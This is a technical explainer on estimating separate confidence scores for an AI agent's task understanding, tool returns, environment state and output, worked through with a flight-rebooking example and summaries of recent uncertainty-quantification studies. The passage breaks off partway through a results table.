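# Separate confidence scores for an AI agent's output, task, tools and environment, and how they decide what gets verified

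## Why an agent needs more than one confidence score

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a result is right. Uncertainty quantification, the field that studies such scores, first focused on single predictions, such as a label for an image or, later, a language model's answer to a question. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system and reading what they return. A score for its final answer leaves out whether the agent had complete information and understood the request. For example, an agent can calculate correctly from an incomplete price list, or correctly carry out a request that nobody made.

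An agent works in a loop. A user sends a request, and the model chooses an action, which may be a tool call, a question to the user or a change to a record. The model then receives an observation, such as a list of fares or the user's reply, and chooses its next action based on everything so far. The whole run, from the request to the final result, is called the trajectory.

### One request, four doubts

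Take an agent at a travel company and a customer who writes "move my Friday flight to the morning". The agent opens the customer's account, finds bookings on two Fridays and settles on the nearer one. It calls a fare tool for that day's morning departures, picks a flight that had free seats when it last read the seat data, 40 minutes ago, and works out the change fee. Its next action would be to change the booking. Four separate things may be wrong at this point, and each has its own confidence (the numbers are invented):

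- Task confidence is the estimated probability that the agent has understood what the user wants. It is 0.55, because the customer may mean the other Friday.
- Tool confidence is the estimated probability that what a tool returned is correct and complete. It is 0.90, because the fare tool may have returned only part of the list.
- Environment confidence is the estimated probability that the agent's assumptions about the outside state it acts on are true now. It is 0.72, because other customers may have taken the seats in the past 40 minutes.
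- Output confidence is the estimated probability that the answer or next action is right, given the agent's reading of the task and the information it has. It is 0.92, because the fee may contain a mistake.

Tool and environment confidence are easy to confuse because both concern information from outside the agent. Tool confidence covers whether the information was accurate and complete when the tool returned it, so a partial fare list lowers it. Environment confidence covers whether the information is still accurate, since the seat data may have changed after the tool returned them. The output confidence of 0.92 applies only to the fee for the Friday that the agent picked and doesn't include the risk that the Friday is wrong.

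Suppose the system keeps only the mean of the four scores, (0.55 + 0.90 + 0.72 + 0.92) / 4 = 0.77. A router, the rule that uses the scores to decide whether to proceed, verify, ask or stop, compares this mean with a threshold of 0.75. It would send work below the threshold to verification, meaning any check before the agent acts, such as a test, a repeated query, a second model, a question to the user or a human review. Because 0.77 is above the threshold, the agent changes the booking without verification, and the probability that it has moved the wrong flight is 0.45.

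The mean is the expected share of the four conditions that hold, but the change is right only if all four hold. The probability of that cannot exceed 0.55, however the doubts depend on one another. A different merging rule, such as taking the lowest score, would have stopped this change, but a merged number still doesn't show which condition is in doubt. If two of the scores were swapped, so that the agent was 0.92 sure of the Friday and 0.55 sure of the fee, the mean, minimum and product would all stay the same. Yet the agent needs to ask the customer a question in the original case and recalculate the fee in the swapped one.

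*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes two ways a single confidence score can fail when a request is underspecified, meaning that it omits a detail the right result depends on. If the agent reports low confidence, nobody can tell whether the request is underspecified or the task is clearly stated but hard. If the agent picks an arbitrary reading and reports high confidence, it can fail silently. Matsnev therefore had the model report two numbers at every step: its confidence in the action, and a request uncertainty from 0 (the goal is fully specified) to 1 (critical details are missing). One minus the request uncertainty is close to task confidence, though the scale measures how much the user left out and is not strictly a probability.

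The test used five language models on simulated shopping and household tasks, with details removed from half of the goals. Matsnev scored the agents on whether they asked for clarification on the incomplete goals but not on the complete ones, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of questions that were warranted with the share of gaps that the agent caught. Adding the second score raised average F1 by about 0.28 over agents with one score, and by about 0.21 over agents with one score that also kept their past scores in memory. However, the mean success rate across all benchmarks was lower with two scores (27.0%) than with one (28.6%), and in the failed runs Matsnev found agents spending much of their reasoning on whether the goal was complete. This is evidence against asking one model for four scores in a single prompt, but weaker evidence against having four scores, since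 some of them can come from elsewhere. For example, a clock is enough to tell that seat data are 40 minutes old.

An agent's confidence in its answer also does not reliably reflect the faults of its tools. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a comparison of scoring methods for agents, cites a study by Xuan and colleagues in which tools that fetch evidence made agents overconfident.

### Telling a good score from a bad one

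A score can be good in two ways that have little to do with each other. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of the cases given 80%, 80% are right. Write $c$ for the confidence and let $Y$ be 1 when the case is right and 0 when it is wrong. A score is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it takes,

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

Discrimination is how well the score ranks right cases above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure of it is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right case $i$ gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong case $j$:

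$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1,\ y_j = 0).$$

Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

For calibration the common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ cases into $B$ groups of similar confidence, takes in each group $I_b$ the gap between the share of right cases and the mean confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

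$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|I_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(I_b) - \text{conf}(I_b)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant score equal to the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which cases are more likely to be right. For example, if an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right and every task is scored 0.70, a router that sends everything below 0.75 to verification will send all 100.

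| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Tasks sent to verification | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 100 | 30 of 30 |
| 0.90 for 60 tasks (54 right), 0.40 for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 40 | 24 of 30 |
| 0.99 and 0.80 for the same two groups | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 of 30 |

With the constant score, the router can only check everything or nothing, depending on whether the threshold is above or below 0.70. The second score lets it find most of the errors with 40 checks. The third score ranks the tasks exactly as well as the second, but its values are too high, so every error goes through unchecked.

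The first and third rows have almost equal Brier scores for opposite reasons. When all cases in a group share one confidence, the Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. That is 0 − 0 + 0.21 for the constant score and about 0.07 − 0.06 + 0.21 for the third row. The Brier score alone therefore does not show whether the problem is miscalibration or poor separation of easy and hard cases.

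Language models tend to fall in the third row. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's confidence was higher than its success rate on every benchmark, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66.

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the groups, and Lin and colleagues note that changing the number or spacing of groups can change which method scores best. Every measure also requires knowing which cases were right, which is a different fact for each of the four confidences. For example, anyone with the fare rules can check the fee, but only the customer knows which Friday they meant.

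### Doubt that knowledge removes

Statisticians and engineers divided uncertainty into two kinds long before AI agents existed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, so more knowledge does not reduce it. Someone who has never seen a certain coin land has both kinds of uncertainty about the next toss. A thousand tosses will reveal whether the coin is biased, but the result of the next one will still be random. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) gives the standard account, in which aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible because the input does not fully determine the outcome.

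The division has an exact form. Let $\theta$ stand for the possible settings of a model that fit the data, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the answer, and $H$ for entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Then

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\bigr] + I(y;\theta \mid x).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the candidate models' individual predictions, and it counts as aleatoric. The last term, the mutual information between answer and model, measures how much the candidates' predictions differ, and it counts as epistemic. This decomposition suits language models poorly because a deployed model has a single fixed set of parameters, which leaves no other candidates to compare it with. The last term is then zero,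 and, as Lin and colleagues observe, the formula counts all remaining uncertainty as aleatoric even when the model simply lacks a fact.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, make a broader case against the division. They argue in part that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose a learner has narrowed its candidates to two, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if defined as disagreement between candidates, but close to zero if defined as the number of candidates left. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, over many methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two numbers carried nearly the same information.

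The argument that matters most for agents starts from their ability to ask questions. When the customer's message arrives, its wording does not settle which day "Friday" means, and no improvement to the model would change that, so the doubt is aleatoric. But the agent can ask the customer, and the reply would remove the doubt, which makes it epistemic. If the agent decides not to ask, the doubt becomes aleatoric again, even though the doubt itself has not changed. Kirchhof and colleagues follow the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the label depends on whether the modeller intends to reduce the uncertainty.

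*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small construction to show that more training data cannot always reduce epistemic uncertainty. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All training examples come from a region where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit, while in a second region the label equals the bit. A prediction for the second region carries one bit of uncertainty, all of which the mutual-information term counts as epistemic. No amount of training data reduces it, because those data contain no information about the bit, but a single observation from the second region removes it. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a way of gathering information, and replaces the two classes with three: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can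 reduce. The doubt about the Friday belongs to the third class, because asking this customer would resolve it, while records of a million other customers would only sharpen the odds.

Kirchhof and colleagues do not want to abolish the old terms, which they think still useful in training models and in choosing which data to collect. They also propose a category that the old pair lacks, underspecification uncertainty, for what the user has left unsaid. If $t$ ranges over the tasks that the user might have in mind, then

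$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x)\,dt.$$

In the flight example, the task confidence is $P(t \mid x)$, which is 0.55 for the nearer Friday. Output confidence covers the other factor, the distribution of answers once the task is fixed. Some researchers would like agents to explain their doubts to people in words, but they concede that calibrated numbers are better when the recipient is another automated system, as a router is.

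### What the agent does and what comes back

Asking what would reduce a doubt leads naturally to asking where it entered. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, build their formulation on the loop itself, and they too use an agent that books flights. Write $A_i$ for the agent's action at turn $i$ and $O_i$ for the observation that comes back. $E_i$ is the environment state: the record of the conversation, which the agent can read in full, together with the state of the outside database, which it sees only through tool calls. The user's first message is $O_0$ and the task specification $E_0$. Each action depends on the previous state and observation, and each observation depends on the action and the current state. With entropy as the measure $U$, the uncertainty of a trajectory $F$ of $T$ turns is a sum:

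$$U(F_{\le T}) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[\,U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)\,\bigr].$$

The first term covers the request, the next covers the agent's own choices, and the last covers what users and tools return. Most earlier methods score only the agent's choices, and many of those score only its final answer. The terms measure uncertainty, so a higher value means more doubt. Subtracting entropy from 1 does not give a confidence score.

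Oh and colleagues tested whether the agent's own model could also supply the last term, using τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which a second language model plays the user. They compared how improbable the user's messages were under the agent's model with how improbable they were under the model that wrote them, and the two distributions were well separated. A model's probabilities describe its own text, so they are a poor guide to what a customer will write, and perhaps to what a database will return.

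On the same benchmark, signals from the agent's choices alone were weak predictors of success or failure. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as agents, Oh and colleagues averaged three signals over each trajectory: two computed from token probabilities, and verbalized confidence, which is the confidence the model states in its own text when asked. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, with several close to chance. This fits the claim that the action term misses much of what goes wrong, but does not prove it, because the signals may be weak measures of that term.

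The formulation has two gaps that matter for the flight. First, entropy measures how unpredictable a return is, not whether it is correct, so a fare tool that always drops the last page of results is perfectly predictable even though its results are always incomplete. Second, the model assumes that the state follows by a fixed rule from the previous state and the agent's action. The state therefore adds no uncertainty of its own, and the model can't account for seats that other passengers buy in the meantime. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable observations and an environment that changes at random may need a different treatment.

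### Other ways to divide the doubt

Lin and colleagues sort the literature by five sources of uncertainty and match each to a response. Aleatoric uncertainty, for example from an underspecified instruction, calls for a clarifying question. Epistemic uncertainty, such as missing or outdated knowledge, calls for retrieval or for handing the case to someone else. Tool and environment uncertainty comes from unreliable services, contradictory search results and an incomplete view of the environment's state, and calls for verification, repeated queries and outside evidence. Accumulated uncertainty arises when an early mistake spreads through later steps, and calls for replanning or a rollback. Inter-agent uncertainty arises when several agents agree because they share the same error, and the system then has to weigh their claims or keep the dissenting view.

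The paper acknowledges that these labels overlap. Two are classical kinds of uncertainty, while the other three describe where uncertainty enters or how it moves. The paper also classes the ambiguous instruction as aleatoric, meaning irreducible, but lists a remedy that reduces it, which illustrates the difficulty Kirchhof and colleagues raised.

The division into task, tool, environment and output is likewise one workable partition among several, and it lines up with the others only roughly.

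| Confidence | Doubt in the flight example | Nearest term in Oh and colleagues | Nearest source in Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which Friday | The request | Aleatoric |
| Tool | Partial fare list | Observations | Tool and environment |
| Environment | Seat data 40 minutes old | None, since the state follows a fixed rule | Tool and environment |
| Output | Change fee | Actions | Mostly epistemic |

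Oh and colleagues treat the customer's answer to a question as an observation, in the same term as a fare list, whereas here it affects task confidence. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes UProp, a framework that separates uncertainty arising at the current step from uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. This helps identify the step where a fault arose, but the inherited uncertainty may be about either the Friday or the fares. Zhang, Cui and colleagues also find that most methods for tool use address whether to call a tool but not how to treat errors in what it returns, which is a good practical reason to give tools their own score.

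It makes sense to score two kinds of doubt separately when they need different checks, as tool and environment doubts do in the flight example. Repeating the query fixes stale seat data, but if the tool truncates its list, the same query returns the same truncated list. Only a second source or a count of the expected results would reveal the missing results. In a system that reads the live state when it acts, the environment score has almost nothing left to measure, and a builder could merge it into the tool score.

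Two of Lin and colleagues' sources of uncertainty have no row in the table. A claim from another agent can go under tool confidence, because it also comes from outside and may be wrong. Accumulated uncertainty is harder to place because it depends on how the steps relate to each other. If the agent picked the wrong Friday at the start, the fares, seats and fee may all be correct, but for a day on which the customer didn't want to change anything.

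## Estimating confidence in the answer or action

In the flight example, output confidence covers the change fee and the call that will change the booking, given the agent's choice of Friday. Almost every method for estimating this confidence comes from research on single questions and answers. Some methods need only the model's text, others need the probabilities of the tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one at a time), and probes need the activations inside the network.

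Whichever method a builder picks, the prompt should state the interpretation the agent has settled on, for example "the booking on Friday 9 October". If repeated samples start from "my Friday flight" instead, some may use the other Friday, and the disagreement will lower a score that should measure only confidence in the fee.

### Asking the model

To get verbalized confidence, the builder asks the model for a number. One common format asks whether the action is right, Yes or No, and then for the probability that this guess is correct, so "No, 0.8" becomes a confidence of 0.2 that the action is right. The method needs only text, and it adds a few tokens if the model states the number alongside each action, or one call if a separate prompt is used. Lin and colleagues trace the method to 2022, when researchers trained dialogue agents to hedge about as often as they were wrong and fine-tuned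 other models to append a probability to their answers.

The confidence scores a model states are usually too high, which recalibration can partly correct. A harder problem to correct is that the model generates these scores the same way it generates any other text. Lin and colleagues note that stated confidence may be right on average and still not reflect the model's internal state in a particular case.

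P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the confidence number a model writes with a token probability. The builder shows the model a question and the answer it proposed, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This requires access to token probabilities and one extra call. The model generates only one token in that call, but it must process everything it is judging, which for an agent may be a long transcript.

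### Token probabilities

A model computes a probability for every token it writes. For an answer of $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$, the usual ways to merge them are the product, the geometric mean and the minimum:

$$c_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j, \qquad c_{\text{geo}} = \Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Bigr)^{1/L}, \qquad c_{\min} = \min_j p_j.$$

Papers often report the negative logarithms of these, so that higher means more doubt. The forms above are the same scores converted to confidences.

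Suppose the call that changes the booking has 12 tokens. Ten have probability 1.00, one in the flight number has 0.80, and the fare class has 0.90. The product is 0.72, the minimum is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.97. The geometric mean is high despite the two uncertain tokens because it averages over ten tokens that the format of the call mostly determines. The product reflects the uncertainty in both tokens, but it also shrinks with length, so a long correct call can score below a short wrong one.

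Computing these scores requires no extra generation, but the provider has to return the token probabilities. The interfaces of frontier models tend not to disclose them (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*).

### Agreement and semantic entropy

A builder who can see only the model's text output can ask the same question several times and use the share of samples that agree with the agent's answer as the confidence score. Each sample requires a separate generation. The builder also needs a way to tell when two samples agree, because "€45" and "45 euros" mean the same thing but are different strings.

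Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts disagreement over meanings. In the original version, a second model trained to recognise entailment compares the samples, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The entropy of the group sizes is then the score. Suppose the agent calculates the change fee ten times:

| Wording | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
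| "€45" | 3 | 45 euros |
| "45 euros" | 2 | 45 euros |
| "The fee is €45" | 2 | 45 euros |
| "€60" | 1 | 60 euros |
| "60 euros" | 1 | 60 euros |
| "No fee applies" | 1 | No fee |

The three meanings have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so with natural logarithms

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.$$

Over the six wordings the entropy would be 1.70, and more than half of that would come from differences in phrasing. The highest possible entropy for ten samples is $\ln 10 = 2.30$, when every sample means something different. Dividing the entropy over meanings, 0.80, by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of $1 - 0.80/2.30 = 0.65$, which still isn't the probability that the fee is right.

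Entropy also describes the whole set of samples, not the answer the agent is about to use. If the agent had chosen €60, the entropy would still be 0.80, although only two samples in ten support that fee. For a router deciding about one answer, the share of samples with the same meaning is more useful, which is 0.7 for €45 and 0.2 for €60. Entropy adds information about how scattered the other samples are. When seven samples agree, it is 0.61 if the other three agree on a rival answer and 0.94 if those three all differ.

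The version used in this example, discrete semantic entropy, needs only the sampled text. Another version also needs token probabilities, because it weights each group by the probabilities of its sampled sequences. Neither version can detect a mistake that the model repeats in all ten samples, because the entropy is then zero.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether its output is right. Azaria and Mitchell trained such classifiers to predict truthfulness in 2023. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass, so repeated sampling is needed only during training. A probe adds almost no computation to a step at run time, but it requires access to the activations, which isn't available for closed models. Supervised probes, the usual kind, also need labelled examples.

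Most of those examples have been factual questions. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can also predict whether an action is correct in a long run with tools. They do cite work by Healy and colleagues (2026) that detects a wrong choice of tool from internal activations before the call runs. Until someone tests whether probes trained on factual questions transfer to actions, a builder should plan to label actions from their own agent.

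### A test on single function calls

Function calls, the structured commands models use to operate tools, are the simplest place to see whether methods designed for sentences still work on actions. Ye and colleagues tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with reference calls. They had each model write its most likely call, then used ten more samples to compute agreement scores. They excluded the 3.4% of calls that wouldn't parse, because they can't run and so can't do damage.

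The product of token probabilities, which took the least compute, did best, with a mean AUROC of 0.76. The minimum token probability and semantic entropy both scored 0.72, the geometric mean of token probabilities 0.71, and P(True) 0.68. A score based only on the number of tokens in the call reached 0.61.

Sampling adds little here because a function call leaves the model few choices. The average token probability was 0.97 for function calls and 0.71 for a set of general-knowledge questions, and ten samples formed an average of 3.4 distinct groups for function calls and 6.4 for the questions. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model added an unrequested argument, the year 1882. Its samples all repeated the mistake and differed only in punctuation, so they agreed in meaning, but the token probabilities dipped slightly at the faulty argument.

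Ye and colleagues also adapted the scores to the format of tool calls. An entailment model identifies equivalent calls poorly. On one model, grouping calls by entailment gave an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.75 for grouping by exact text match. Parsing the calls and ignoring the order of named arguments raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74 on average. For the product, they kept only the tokens where the model makes a real choice, such as function names, parameters and values. Discrimination rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, which was not statistically significant, but a smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.091.

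These differences matter less than the gain from using any decent score. On the hardest set, where the model had to choose among several functions and make several calls, withholding the least confident 30% of answers raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. With 30 samples, or with a higher sampling temperature (a setting that makes the output more varied), semantic entropy matched or slightly exceeded the plain product, but it took many times as much computation.

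Accuracy also did not rise consistently with the P(True) score. Calls scored near 0.2 were right about 75% of the time, those near 0.5 only 63%, and those near 0.8 about 90%. No rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can therefore calibrate them.

The test comes close to measuring output confidence as defined here, because the request and all the available functions were in the prompt and the only question was whether the call was right. However, the models were small, and none had to continue working from the result of its call.

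### What changes when the agent keeps going

Agreement between samples becomes hard to define in a longer run. Lin and colleagues give examples of different database queries that return the same result, and of identical calls that return different results because the environment has changed. The flight agent might ask for all departures before noon in one sample and for the whole day's departures sorted by time in another. Parsing the queries doesn't show that both lead to the same morning flights. Conversely, two identical seat queries 40 minutes apart can return different answers, so disagreement between full reruns may come from changes in the airline's data rather than from the model.

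A builder can deal with part of this by writing an equivalence rule for each tool. For queries that only read data, the simplest rule is to run both queries and compare the results. That doesn't work for a call that changes a booking, because the check should happen before the call runs.

Repeated sampling also takes more compute, since an agent that draws ten samples at each of 12 steps generates 120 outputs instead of 12. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, a plan for estimating confidence in tool-using agents, estimates that this fallback takes roughly 5 to 10 times the compute of normal inference when token probabilities are unavailable. Resampling the whole run also repeats every tool call and every message to the user. Researchers can reset a simulated airline after each run, but a company can't move a customer's flight three extra times to see whether the agent is consistent. It would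 need a copy of the booking system or a mode that simulates changes.

Token probabilities still take little compute to obtain, but they cover a smaller part of what can go wrong because they describe only the text that the agent's own model wrote. Mao adds that an early error can make later steps look safer, since a confident wrong action can return a misleading observation that the agent treats as evidence in the next step.

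A related weakness of self-assessment is that the model judges a transcript made up largely of its own earlier work, so a false assumption from step 2 is part of the evidence at step 10. Lin and colleagues add that estimating confidence in an action requires predicting how the environment will respond, which the model may not have learned to do in training.

### Three families of methods on complete runs

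*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, by Dylan Bouchard and Mohit Singh Chauhan, tests how well confidence scores still predict an agent's success on multi-turn tasks. It covers five models (GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) and four datasets: 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, and 114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench. For each task, the agent did one main run at temperature 0 and three reruns at 0.7. The benchmark marked the main run as a success or failure, and the paper measured how well each confidence score predicted that mark.

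The token-probability scores were computed for each turn, using only the tokens of the agent's actions. Each was then reduced to a single value for the run by taking the first turn's score, the last turn's score, the mean or the minimum. For self-assessment, the model received the transcript up to its final action, along with the company policy and tool descriptions, and gave either P(True) or a verbalized confidence.

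The agreement scores compared the main run with the reruns. One checked whether the final messages contradicted each other. Four others compared the types of action that the agent took. The most successful of these, action-set consistency, takes the set $S$ of action types in the main run and the set $S_j$ in each of $m$ reruns, and averages their overlap:

$$\text{ASC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|S \cap S_j|}{|S \cup S_j|}.$$

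If the main run looks up the booking, searches fares, changes the booking and messages the customer, and a rerun does all of this except the change, the overlap is 3/4. The score ignores the arguments of each call, so a rerun that moves the customer to a different flight still counts as full agreement. The last agreement score avoids this problem by using a separate language model to read two transcripts and judge whether they reached the same outcome. Where the database could show whether the outcomes matched, 88% of the pairs that the judge called equivalent were equivalent, and it recognised 93% of the equivalent pairs.

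| Family | Extra work per task | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 1 model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement of final messages | 3 reruns, 6 entailment checks | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement of actions | 3 reruns | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement of outcomes, by a judge | 3 reruns, 3 judge calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The means are biased upward for families with many variants, because they use the best variant for each pair of model and dataset. Token probabilities still came second from last with at least 12 variants, while the judge reached 0.686 with a single score.

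Token probabilities failed mainly because no rule for combining scores across turns worked in every setting. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest per-turn geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks, where failed attempts tended to have higher confidence than successful ones. Of the 240 combinations of score, model and dataset in the main comparison, 91 did worse than chance, but only 21 by enough to rule out sampling noise. Token probabilities did well on single function calls because they were used to predict only whether those same tokens were correct. Here they were used to predict the outcome of a whole conversation, much of which the agent didn't write.

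Self-assessment transferred better, but unevenly. P(True) had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models on the Berkeley tasks, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. A model's skill at the task didn't explain the spread. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but their AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66.

Agreement worked best where the agent often succeeded. The outcome judge reached 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, but only 0.342 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where that model completed 11%. Bouchard and Chauhan looked at pairs of runs to find out why. Across τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% where one did and 40% where both failed. An agent that keeps failing in the same way therefore looks consistent, and on a task it rarely solves, most of the agreement comes from these repeated failures.

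They also tried sampling without rerunning the task. At each of 647 decision points in GPT-4o-mini's airline runs, they kept the transcript fixed and sampled only the next action, five times. The best AUROC was 0.588, compared with 0.647 for the judge with full reruns. With only 12 successful runs, the difference may be noise, and neither result is clearly better than chance. This is discouraging for live systems, which often can sample only the next action.

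Perhaps the most useful comparison is with run length, which involves no uncertainty estimation. Failed runs tend to be longer, so Bouchard and Chauhan also ranked runs by their number of turns, counting shorter runs as more likely to succeed. Their turn-count AUROCs average about 0.66 over the 15 pairs of model and domain in τ²-bench, compared with 0.59 for P(True), 0.53 for the best fixed token-probability rule, and 0.68 for the outcome judge with three reruns. They didn't combine the scores, so the others may add information beyond run length. Still, any score that costs money should first outperform turn count.

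The confidence intervals on these results are wide, typically about 0.10 in either direction and more on the smallest sets. On airline tasks, the best agreement score was higher than the best self-assessment score for all five models, but the gap was clearly larger than zero only for Qwen3.5-9B. The agents also wrote their actions as plain text so that token probabilities would be visible, whereas most deployed agents use a provider's built-in tool calling. A check on retail tasks suggests that this difference matters little for agreement scores, since the judge's AUROC was 0.759 with text and 0.761 with built-in calling.

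For a system with four scores, the main limitation is that the study marks a run as failed whatever the cause, including mistakes by the simulated user. A perfect measure of output confidence alone would still miss failures with other causes, so its AUROC would be imperfect. The study therefore shows how well each method predicts whether a run will succeed, which is a harder test than an output confidence score needs to pass.

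### Choosing by access and budget

How to estimate confidence depends on what the score covers. A score for a single answer or tool call must be ready before the agent acts on it. A score for a finished run can use the whole transcript, but it comes too late to prevent changes the agent has already made.

| Access and budget | One answer or call, before it takes effect | A finished run |
|---|---|---|
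| Text only, no extra calls | Confidence stated with the action | Number of turns |
| Text only, one extra call | Confidence from a separate prompt | Stated confidence over the transcript |
| Text only, several samples | Share of samples with the same meaning or the same parsed call | Agreement of actions or outcomes, if a test copy of the environment exists |
| Token probabilities | Product over the tokens that involve a choice | P(True) over the transcript |
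| Activations and labelled actions | Probe trained on the agent's own actions | Little direct evidence |

When token probabilities are available, their product is the natural first choice for a single call, because it needs no extra sampling and did at least as well as ten samples in the function-call test. For a finished run, Bouchard and Chauhan recommend self-assessment as the broadly useful method that takes the least compute. They recommend reruns where the stakes justify them or where the system already does several runs for another reason. Even one rerun helps. The outcome judge averaged 0.63 on τ²-bench with one rerun and 0.68 with three. On tasks that the agent usually fails, agreement between runs is a poor choice regardless of the number of reruns.

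A system can also use different methods at different steps. The flight agent could calculate the fee ten times, because it has already retrieved the fare rules and each repetition takes only a short generation. The call that changes the booking needs a score from a single attempt, such as the product of the token probabilities for the date, flight number and fare class, which the system can compute before it sends the call.

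## Estimating whether the task has been understood

Output confidence can't reveal a misread request, because it is conditional on the agent's reading of that request. If the customer in the flight example meant Friday 16 October, not 9 October, the agent will make a correctly priced change to the wrong flight. The token probabilities for the date may be close to 1, because the agent's notes name 9 October. Ten recalculations of the fee will agree, because they all start from the same booking. A second model that compares the planned call with the customer's message may find nothing wrong, since the call does move a Friday flight to the morning.

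Rerunning the task from the original message would expose the problem only if the reruns chose different dates. A model that habitually takes the nearest date will choose 9 October every time, even if 45% of the customers who write this sentence mean a later flight. Its reruns then agree because of the habit, and their agreement is little evidence of what customers want. Estimating task confidence requires considering other readings of the request, which a builder can arrange in several ways.

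### Rating the request before acting

The method that needs the least computation is to have the model rate the request before it chooses an action. Matsnev uses a scale with three described points:

- 0: the goal specifies every relevant detail, so only one reading is correct.
- 0.5: the goal leaves at least one choice open, and the user probably has a preference they didn't state.
- 1: critical details are missing, and many readings are equally valid.

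At each step, the model writes its reasoning, the request score and an explanation of that score before it writes an action and its confidence in that action. If the request score is 0.5 or higher, the action must be a request for clarification. The scores and explanations stay in the agent's history, so the model can use them in later steps.

Having two possible Fridays fits the description of 0.5, which converts to a task confidence of 0.5. This is close to the 0.55 in the flight example only by coincidence, because the same description would still fit if there were bookings on five Fridays, and a guess would then be right much less often.

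Matsnev's test comes from a single-author preprint of June 2026. It used shopping tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and household tasks from ALFWorld, where the agent acts through text commands. The incomplete shopping requests lacked details such as colour, and the household ones lacked either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". When an agent asked about an incomplete goal, the simulation gave it the original goal and the run continued.

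Each of the five models attempted 100 tasks per method and benchmark. Agents in the two single-score baselines, one with a memory of past scores and one without, could also ask for clarification. The table gives their F1 for asking when the goal was incomplete and not asking when it was complete.

| Model | WebShop: one score | WebShop: one score, kept | WebShop: two scores | ALFWorld: one score | ALFWorld: one score, kept | ALFWorld: two scores |
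|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
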